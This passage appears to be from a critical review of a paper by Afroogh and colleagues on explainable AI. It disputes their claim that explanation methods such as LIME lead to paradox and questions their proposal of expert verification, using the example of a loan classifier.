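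An incomplete explanation also doesn't have to leave anything opaque. The explanation {s, ¬d} leaves out how the classifier treats people with guarantors, but a solver can prove exactly what it guarantees, and no third system has to explain how it relates to the network. LIME usually comes without such a guarantee, so the complaint is more justified there. Even so, one can measure how often LIME's proxy disagrees with the classifier without starting an endless series of explanations.

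The resemblance to Russell's paradox is also slight, because no proxy has to be both complete and incomplete. Part of the conclusion follows from the paper's glossary, which defines explainable AI as using a proxy that is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness.

Afroogh and colleagues are more convincing when they say that accurate explanations are often too complicated for users and simple ones are often inaccurate, and when they cite user studies in which explanations led people to rely on wrong outputs. These problems are serious, but they are trade-offs and empirical findings rather than paradoxes.

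Their main alternative is for experts to verify a system's outputs and certify its performance. This could protect applicants from a bad classifier, but it wouldn't tell Cara what to change. Verification also requires a definition of a correct output. For a loan, that presumably depends on whether the applicant would have repaid, which the bank never learns for the applicants it refuses.
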